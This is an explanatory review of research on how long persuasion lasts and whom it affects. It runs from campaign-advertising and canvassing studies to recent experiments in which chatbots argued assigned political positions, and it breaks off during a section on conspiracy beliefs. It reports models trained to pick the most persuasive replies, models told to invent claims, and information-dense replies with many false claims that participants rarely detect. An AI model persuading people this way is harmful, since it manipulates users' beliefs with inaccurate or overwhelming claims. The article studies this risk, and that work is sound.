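# How long AI persuasion lasts, whom it affects, and what this means for manipulation risk

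## What persuasion experiments measure, and what they found before chatbots

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people think or do. How much it matters depends heavily on how long its effects last and whom it affects.

The main worry is manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, whereas rational persuasion offers them reasons they can examine. A company that runs a chatbot with millions of users could set it to favour one side of a question. To find out what effect that would have, researchers use a kind of experiment that political scientists had long run on television advertisements, leaflets, phone calls and door-to-door canvassing. Those older experiments seemed to show that persuasion has small effects that are similar for everyone and fade over time, and much of today's debate starts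 from those findings.

### How the experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a ten-minute conversation makes people keener on building housing on a disused railway yard. They recruit 2,000 people and ask each of them, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agree with the plan. A computer then picks 1,000 of them at random to have the conversation. The other 1,000, the control group, chat about gardening for ten minutes. Everyone answers the same question again straight afterwards, and once more a month later. The averages might look like this:

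| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation group | 50 | 62 | 57 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' changes. Right after the conversation it is 10 percentage points (points on a 0 to 100 scale), because the treatment group rose by 12 and the control group rose by 2. The control group rose without hearing about housing, perhaps because answering the question once had made people think about it, or because of something in the news. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the control group shows what would have happened anyway. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The experiment can work without asking the question beforehand, but asking it makes the estimate more precise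 and shows where each person started.

A month later, the effect has fallen from 10 points to 4. This decline is called decay. Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after exposure, here 40%. That figure is uncertain because both effects are estimated with error and some people never answer the second survey.

Not every study uses a 0 to 100 scale, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations to compare them. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out people's answers are around the average. If the answers about the railway yard have an SD of 25 points, a 10-point effect is 0.4 SD. The converted figure also depends on who is in the sample. Among people who disagreed less to begin with, with an SD of 20 points, the same 10-point effect would be 0.5 SD.

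A 10-point rise in average agreement does not mean that 10% of people switched sides. All of the following produce it:

- Everyone moves up by 10 points. If half the group stood at 20 and half at 80, they end at 30 and 90, and nobody has crossed the midpoint.
- Everyone moves up by 10 points, but 400 of the 1,000 had been sitting at 45. Those 400 cross, so 40% of the group changes sides.
- One person in ten goes from total opposition to total support and the rest do not budge. This is what many readers picture, and it is probably the least realistic case.
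- Six people in ten move up by 25 points while the other four move down by 12.5.

The same result can therefore be reported as very different numbers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive chat about a universal basic income moved opinion by 0.36 SD. They also report this as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and as 21 percentage points after recoding one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote. The last figure is a net change, so 21 more supporters per hundred people could mean that 21 were won over, or that 30 were won over and 9 turned against the policy.

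### Small effects

Researchers have looked hardest for persuasion in election campaigns, and on the whole they have found very little. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments and added nine studies of their own. A field experiment tests persuasion in its natural setting. Here, real campaigns wrote the messages and chose which voters to target, and in most of the studies they then contacted a random selection of those voters.

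In the existing studies, campaign contact during the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by 0.13 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate this as one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The effect can fairly be expressed as a number of voters because a vote is a yes-or-no outcome, but that number is net, meaning voters gained minus voters lost.

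Most of that evidence came from mail and other impersonal contact. The few studies of phone calls and doorstep visits were too imprecise to settle anything, even though conversation is the form of contact one would most expect to work. So Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door, during two elections in 2015 and the general election of 2016. Voters first enrolled in an online survey with dozens of questions on many topics, so that they would not connect it with a canvasser's later visit. In the randomised studies, canvassers then delivered either the political message or an unrelated one, and the researchers compared only voters who had opened the door to one or the other. With these studies included, personal contact in the last two months before an election had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50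 to 1.66.

In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week after the visits, so incompetent canvassing does not explain the general-election results. Across the ballot measures in the collection, where people vote on a single proposal, campaign contact moved the vote by 3.2 points on average. Voters in the primary and the ballot measures could not use party labels to choose a side. In a general election, most people decide by party label, and by the autumn they have already heard from both sides and kept the arguments they wanted to keep.

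That explanation affects how widely the near-zero figure applies. The figure describes contests between two familiar parties in the final weeks, when campaigning is heaviest. A chatbot arguing about one policy that its user has hardly considered is closer to the ballot measures, where the effect was 3 points, well above zero.

Field results like these leave it unclear whether persuasion was weak from the start or had worn off by the time of the survey. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, avoided this problem by measuring opinions immediately, before any effect could fade. In 29 separate weeks between March and election day in 2016, they showed a new national sample either that week's presidential campaign advertisements or, for the control group, a car insurance advertisement, and then asked about the candidates.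 Nobody in the treatment groups could miss the message by leaving the room. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

The effects were still small. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a 100-point scale. It moved intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

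This measures the effect of one more advertisement on people living through a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands of them. Coppock and his co-authors acknowledge that their data cannot show whether small effects add up from one viewing to the next, and that a whole campaign could matter a great deal if they do. They did find that advertisements worked about as well in battleground states, where many more aired, as elsewhere, which hints that the hundredth viewing is not much less effective than the tenth.

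### Similar effects across groups

An average effect close to zero can hide large effects that cancel out, as when an advertisement strongly attracts one party's voters and strongly repels the other's. A moderator is a characteristic, such as party, education or prior knowledge, with which the size of an effect varies. Theories of persuasion had proposed many moderators.

Coppock and colleagues designed their 59 experiments to look for this kind of variation, and found little. Democrats responded 0.035 points more than Republicans on the favourability scale, a difference smaller than its margin of error. Independents, who are supposed to be more persuadable, were no easier to persuade. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group paid for them.

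The "similar" effects are better described as no group reacting very strongly than as every group reacting the same. The researchers estimate that the true effects of different advertisements on vote choice have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around their average of 0.7. That variation is modest in absolute terms, and the data are also compatible with no real variation at all. But an advertisement at the upper end of that spread would gain a candidate more than 4 points.

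In a partial exception, advertisements on the Democratic side raised favourability among Democrats by 0.106 points, while those on the Republican side had no detectable effect on them. Republicans showed no such preference for their own side's messages. The article also understated the evidence for differences between groups in one of its statistical tests. For vote choice, it gave a probability of 0.96 of seeing at least this much variation if everyone responded alike. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the figure to 0.096, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for declaring a difference. For favourability, the same test did find differences.

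*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) makes the broader case for similarity, drawing on 23 randomised experiments by the count of EGAP, a research network. Coppock finds that people on opposite sides of an issue update "in the same direction by about the same amount". This contradicts the belief that political arguments backfire by pushing people who dislike a piece of information the other way. But moving in the same direction doesn't bring the two sides closer. If supporters of a policy average 70 and opponents 30, and a good argument moves both up by 5, they end at 75 and 35, still 40 points apart. Continued bitter disagreement is therefore not evidence that persuasion fails.

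Coppock's finding of parallel movement applies only to people who receive the same information, and there is no reason to expect it among people who receive different information. The advertising study is also limited because its surveys were too short to measure several of the moderators that psychologists care about most, including personality, interest in politics and enjoyment of effortful thinking.

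The canvassing studies include a case in which the same message seemed to move people in opposite directions. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Kalla and Broockman report that, in response, Black voters seemed to warm to the Democratic candidate and white voters seemed to cool on him. The canvassers' organisation had not expected this and learned of it only by running an experiment. It then took many white voters off its lists. Kalla and Broockman warn that the result could be a fluke because such results are rare.

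Prior knowledge is the other moderator with some evidence behind it. A mailing told Oregon voters who favoured abortion rights that their senator did not consistently share their position, which many of them had not realized. It shifted their vote by about 4 percentage points. In general, Broockman told The Ringer, a culture and politics website, "it's easier to persuade people about things they know less about."

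### Effects that fade within days or weeks

The cleanest evidence that persuasion fades comes from an experiment in Texas. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomly set when its television ads would start in 18 of the state's media markets and how heavily they would run. The experiment involved about $2 million of advertising and daily telephone interviews with about 1,000 registered voters (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*).

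In the week the advertisements aired, they raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points per 1,000 gross rating points (enough for the average household to see the advertisement about ten times), according to a passage from the study quoted in Washington Monthly (2012). A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, says the maximum volume cost about $3 million a week, or less than five dollars per persuaded voter, and that little of the effect remained a week or two later.

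Kalla and Broockman compared this experiment with three others that had measured the same voters, or the same electorate, more than once. The figures below are effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For Texas, they use a slightly different estimate from the same experiment.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured soon | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
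|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, state legislative special election | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

The brackets show that the Ohio data only narrowly rule out a later effect of nearly 6 points, so on its own that study is weak evidence of fading. The argument for fading rests on the agreement of all four studies. The last column shows, as retention figures do not, that the same contact that had worked in summer mostly failed in autumn, so a campaign could not simply repeat it when it counted.

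*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) is the usual reference for how fast persuasion fades. It is an observational study rather than an experiment. The researchers matched daily records of which advertisements ran where to about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential race, and to a smaller survey covering races for governor, Senate and House in 2006. Because campaigns chose where to advertise, the researchers had to adjust statistically for everything else that differed between places. In one reassuring check, the presidential advertisements had no effect on respondents who never watched television news.

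By one estimate, a presidential advertisement lost half its effect in about four days, and 5 to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks. In lower-level races, the half-life was one or two days, with no sign of a lasting effect. These estimates depend heavily on the type of curve fitted to the data. For the presidential race, the half-life could be anywhere from 2 to 11 days.

Two of their other results suggest that persuasion can affect how people vote even when it fades quickly. First, county voting records show that each viewing of an advertisement the day before the 2000 election had roughly 28 times the effect on votes of a viewing in the preceding six weeks. Hill and his co-authors write of the lower-level races that votes can be "rented in these elections but not bought". Second, when presidential advertising ran without a break for six weeks, the remaining effects of the first five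 weeks added up to about as much on election day as the effect of the whole final week.

Hill and colleagues explain why persuasion fades with a distinction from psychology. Some people judge a message as they receive it and remember their judgment, which can last after they have forgotten the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement stops influencing them once it no longer comes to mind. Judging a message as it arrives takes effort, and most people don't make that effort for campaign advertising. In one experiment Hill and colleagues cite, strong arguments about urban growth had lost most of their effect after 21 days, except among the small number of people who most enjoy thinking things through.

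This account fits an odd pattern in their data, in which larger immediate effects decayed faster. Less educated viewers changed their opinions most at first but reverted soonest. Those with a middle level of education changed less but stayed persuaded longer, and the most educated barely changed. If this pattern holds generally, the effect right after exposure, which most experiments report, is a poor guide to how much persuasion lasts and may even be wrong about who stays most persuaded.

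Persuasion can fade more slowly than it did in Texas. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. After a week, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% for three messages. But three messages did not move people further than one, and their advantage in durability had gone by the eighth week, when 6 to 8% of the effect remained in both groups.

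### A conversation that lasted

The main exception to all this is a 2015 canvassing experiment in Miami, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016). Canvassers, some of them transgender, called on voters unannounced to talk about discrimination against transgender people. Broockman and Kalla had reason to test the method carefully, because in May 2015 *Science* retracted a much-publicised article by LaCour and Green that had claimed lasting effects from similar doorstep talks about same-sex marriage (PBS).

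The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters to recruit them for a survey that appeared unrelated to the experiment, and 1,825 answered. They randomly assigned half of these people to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. Of the 1,825, 501 came to the door, and the researchers surveyed them after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters for their views and showed a video with both sides of the case. Then, instead of reciting arguments, they asked each voter to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether that helped them understand what transgender people go through. Warmth towards transgender people rose by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer" relative to the recycling group. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay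 men and lesbians had risen by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference from the recycling group was still there at three months. Both Democrats and Republicans moved, which is consistent with the claim of similar effects.

(The website Autostraddle reported that the conversations changed the attitudes of one voter in ten. That may be the 10-point average turned into a head count, which is the misreading described earlier; a 10-point average is just as compatible with most people moving a little.)

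At six weeks, the researchers showed everyone an attack advertisement against laws protecting transgender people. Support for the local law fell in both groups but remained higher among voters who had had the conversation. By three months the advertisement's effect had disappeared and the conversation's had not, which is perhaps the experiment's most telling result. However, the evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on attitudes, because no difference between the groups appeared until the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and the later differences are only just statistically significant.

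Broockman and Kalla say they cannot be certain which part of their canvassing conversations made the change last. Dialogue may be the reason. If opinions last when people have worked them out for themselves, a conversation that makes a person talk, remember and weigh things up should have a longer effect than a thirty-second television ad. But dialogue alone is not a sufficient explanation, because the canvassers in Ohio also talked to people on their doorsteps, and their effect had gone by election day. Following a script, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it, so the voter mostly listened. They were also discussing candidates with party labels in the middle of a campaign. Either difference could explain why the effect faded, and these studies cannot separate them.

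None of this research tested a persuader that could answer each person's objections at almost no cost. A television advertisement is the same for everyone who sees it. A good canvasser can respond to what a voter says, but the Miami experiment needed 56 canvassers to hold 501 conversations. A chatbot can respond this way to anyone who opens the page, so the older findings may not apply to chatbots, each for a different reason. Effects may have been small because nobody addressed each listener's main objection. People may have shifted in the same direction by similar amounts because they all received the same information. Most of the effects that faded came from messages that required nothing of the audience.

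*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to bring about at scale even when AI use is widespread, partly because most people will continue to consume little political news. This prediction is partly about how often people will encounter political persuasion, so it could prove right even if a chatbot's effects lasted as long as those of the canvassers in Miami.

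## How one AI conversation changes political attitudes, and how much remains months later

In studies since 2024, a conversation of about ten minutes with one of the stronger chatbots has moved people's agreement with a policy by 8 to 14 points out of 100. Most of that change fades within months, but a small part remained in the longest follow-up so far, five to ten months after the conversations.

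### Conversation against a written message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, all adults in the United Kingdom. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so the total represents 42,357 different people.

Each participant received a political issue at random, rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in their own words. Most then exchanged text messages with one of 19 large language models. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a fixed position, whatever the participant thought. The 707 positions covered subjects from housing to national security. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine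 minutes. Then they rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

In the first experiment, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.4 points. A March 2025 version later moved it by 11.8 points. A model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) moved it by 1.2 points, too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

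To see whether conversation itself adds anything, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation added another 2.9. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. The article reports these gains as 41% and 52%, but 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. For both models, the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

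A month later, the researchers questioned participants from the first experiment again. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had dropped from 8.8 points to 3.2, leaving 36% of the original effect. In a second round of conversations, which covered nearly 700 issues instead of ten, it had dropped from 9.0 points to 3.8, leaving 42%. The effect of the written message fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, leaving 50%, according to the article's supplement.

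After a month, the effect of conversation was only 0.2 points larger than that of a short text. This is some evidence against the idea that dialogue is what made the Miami canvassers' effect last, but it doesn't refute it. The one-month estimates (2.1 to 4.2 points for conversation, 1.5 to 4.5 for the text) are imprecise enough that the true difference could be a point or more in either direction. The Miami canvassers also used an approach quite different from listing reasons.

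### Why some conversations persuade more than others

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or present plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive.

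"Deep canvassing", the Miami technique of drawing people out before arguing with them, did worse than the bare instruction. The researchers caution that the technique may suit a human better than a machine. They also compared only the immediate effects, whereas the main argument for deep canvassing is that its effect lasts.

To find out what the successful conversations had in common, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify every checkable factual claim, 466,769 in all. Professional fact-checkers got similar counts on a sample. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight instructions to compare. Better evidence comes from all the combinations of model, training and instruction, across which the number of claims accounted for 44%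 of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models that commercial developers had trained, it accounted for 75%.

The pattern also held when the researchers trained for persuasion directly. They built a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the two Llama models that used this method, the number of claims also rose.

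When models made more claims, more of them were often false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Another model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to inform. This is a weak test, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

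In the conversations that combined the most persuasive options the researchers tried, the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o without any of the special training, so they don't show whether the additional persuasion would last as well as the rest.

### Smaller effects on candidates people already know

People's views on policies are easy to change, since many have never thought much about them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied national elections, where persuasion is harder. They randomly gave each participant a chatbot that argued for one candidate or one that argued for the rival, rather than comparing a persuasive chatbot with none. The effect is the difference between these two groups, so if both chatbots are equally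 persuasive, each accounts for half of it.

| Election | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots, on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2024, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada 2025, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland 2025, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot. Half of the American gap is about 1.4 points. This is not far from the effect of a single campaign advertisement, which raised a candidate's favourability by a little over one point in a hundred in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ. Half of the Canadian or Polish gap is about 5 points, much more than the effect of any ordinary advertisement.

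It is unclear why the American effect was so much smaller. Familiarity may be one reason, since Trump and Harris were probably better known to their voters than the candidates elsewhere, and the older campaign research suggests that persuasion is weak when people have already heard both sides. But the experiments also differed in timing, instructions and some of the models used. A fourth experiment fits the familiarity explanation. In Massachusetts, chatbots argued for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Among 99 strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group. Both groups were small and the margins of error were wide, but the effects were far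 larger than any in the presidential race.

Lin and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that facts matter. In Canada and Poland, they told some of the chatbots, chosen at random, to avoid facts and evidence. The gap shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This experiment tested whether removing facts reduces persuasion, while counting claims shows only that persuasive conversations contain many of them.

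In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the manuscript's title at the time), one referee doubted that 2 or 3 points on such a scale would matter in a real election. Another pointed out that a committed partisan's move from 100 to 98 has no practical importance. An additional analysis in the supplement partly addresses these objections. Participants who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and the equivalent figure for Trump was 2.2. These figures measure stated intentions, and nobody checked how participants voted.

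More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered again. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect remained, based on whether people who had moved further during the conversation were also further from their starting point at the follow-up. For each point of immediate change, 0.34 points remained. This method has more statistical power than comparing the two groups again, which is why the researchers committed to it in advance. Its weakness is that nobody randomised how far each person moved, so someone who was warming to Harris anyway could look as if the conversation had lastingly persuaded them. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings.

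The direct comparison of the randomised groups gives 26% instead, or about three-quarters of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The results on voting intentions are also unclear. At follow-up, the difference in intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 points, nearly all of the original effect, while the difference in intended votes for Trump had disappeared. Because the two questions are almost the same, this contrast looks more like noise than a real difference between the candidates.

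The follow-up also bears on the older idea that a judgment can outlast the memory of the message behind it. The researchers asked participants what they remembered of the conversation. The estimated share of the change that lasted was larger among those who remembered anything at all, but the difference was not clear.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether humans could persuade as well as AI in the same text chat, which the evidence above does not show. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. The models included several versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, all instructed to supply information.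 The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The researchers also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

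| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the unusually thorough coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

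The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and speed (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over it, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After taking that number into account, the researchers found no detectable difference in effect between human and AI persuaders.

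This strongly supports the explanation from facts, with two reservations. First, slowing the AI changed the length of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of speed, length and number of claims. Second, making many claims might persuade people in several ways. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these possibilities with their data. The last is the most worrying, particularly because participants were almost unable to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

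The chat rules may also have held back the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would be faster.

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to answer again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people did, just over two-thirds of the original participants. The median delay was ten months for most of them and five months for those in the experiment with canvassers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4). This difference is more precise than the estimate of either effect because it does not depend on the control group. The researchers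 had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it hardly applies to the 11 points that faded, some of which may have been politeness that ended with the survey.

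There was also some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human one. Long messages that arrive instantly give people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading.

### Attitudes and actions

Campaigns and charities usually try to change people's minds in order to get them to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which conversations with AI got people to sign petitions and donate money. Effects on attitudes were unrelated to effects on behaviour. Information-dense conversations, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

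If that holds generally, a chatbot's effect on people's opinions does not predict its effect on their behaviour, and the number of claims it makes helps explain only the effect on opinions. An evaluation could then rank models correctly by how much they change opinions and still be wrong about how much they change behaviour.

The fourth experiment in the 2026 series therefore measured behaviour directly. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, rather than just list facts, because this approach had worked in the study of political actions. People who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser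 gave 7 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did also gave larger amounts.

People give away a pound they have just received from researchers more easily than their own money, so this is weak evidence about larger donations, let alone votes. It shows that a suitable instruction can change both attitudes and actions, though the same conversation rarely has the largest effect on both.

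About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This does not show that the effect on giving fades faster than the effect on attitudes. If 14% of the AI's original effect on giving had survived, as it did for attitudes, the remaining effect would have been 3 pence. The study could easily have missed an effect that small, because the comparison with the control group had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence even right after the conversations, when everyone was still taking part.

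How long persuasion lasts may not be the main concern for donations, because the charity keeps the money even if the donor's enthusiasm fades within months.

### Do AI's effects last longer, or only start larger?

The next table brings the follow-ups together. Each retention range comes from dividing both ends of the interval at follow-up by the immediate effect. This ignores the smaller uncertainty in the immediate effect, so the true ranges are a little wider.

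| Study | Outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Retention | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversation on 10 issues | Agreement with a policy | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% | 24–48% |
| Same study, conversation on nearly 700 issues | Agreement with a policy | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% | 32–51% |
| Same study, written message | Agreement with a policy | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% | 25–74% |
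| Lin and colleagues, United States | Candidate preference, gap between opposing chatbots | Over 1 month | 2.9 | About 0.7, not distinguishable from zero | 26% (34% by the correlational method) | Includes zero |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | Agreement with a policy | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% | 3–26% |
| Same study, human persuaders | Agreement with a policy | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% | Below zero to 26% |
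| Same study, AI | Donation from a £1 bonus | About 4.5 months | 21 pence | Not detectable | Unknown | Unknown |
| Same study, canvassers | Donation from a £1 bonus | About 4.5 months | 7 pence | Not detectable | Unknown | Unknown |

The attitude rows come from different models, issues and participants, so we can't simply treat the figures of about 40% after a month and 14% after most of a year as points on one curve. Fitting such a curve is a problem in its own right.

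Only the 2026 follow-up compares AI with humans on the same issues over the same delays. After ten months, 14% of the AI's initial effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The AI's effect may be more durable, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish that. If human persuasion had also kept 14% of its effect, about 1 point would have remained, well inside the interval for humans, and the AI's lead would have been about 0.8 points, inside the interval for the lead. The results are therefore consistent with both effects fading at the same rate, with the AI still ahead after ten months because it started with nearly twice the effect. The data do make it unlikely that AI persuasion fades much faster than human persuasion.

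Comparisons with older studies don't settle whether AI persuasion lasts longer, either. GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of its effect after a month, while a single message about climate change had kept only about a third after one week, but differences in the subjects, surveys and countries may explain the gap. The longest-lasting effect came from human canvassers in Miami and was still there after three months. Little of the human effect lasted in the 2026 study, and a reliance on facts is unlikely to explain why. In 71% of the human conversations in its first two experiments, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. But they were typing about policy, whereas the Miami canvassers talked face to face about prejudice, and either difference may affect how long a change lasts.

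On current evidence, the main difference between AI and human persuasion is that AI has a larger initial effect. That effect probably fades at a similar proportional rate to the effect of people arguing about the same policies in the same chat window.

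## How AI conversations change factual and conspiracy beliefs, and why some changes last

Chatbots' political arguments lose more than half of their effect within a month, but in the best-known experiment on conspiracy theories, researchers detected no fading after two months. This may be partly because researchers were trying to change different things in the two kinds of experiment.

A factual belief is about what is true, such as whether astronauts landed on the moon, while an attitude is for or against something, such as building housing on a disused railway yard. Most attitudes rest on many considerations. A chatbot may persuade someone that the housing would lower rents, but a week later that person may be stuck in traffic and thinking about the extra cars it would bring. A factual belief can rest on far fewer considerations. Someone might think NASA staged the landing because the flag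 seems to flutter where there is no wind. Once they learn that a rod along the top edge held the flag out, they no longer have that reason, and nothing in the following week is likely to restore it.

If that is right, changes in factual beliefs should outlast changes in attitudes. The results so far fit the idea, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

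In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who gave a rating of at least 50. A random group of them then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their reasons and instructions to talk them out of it. The control group chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

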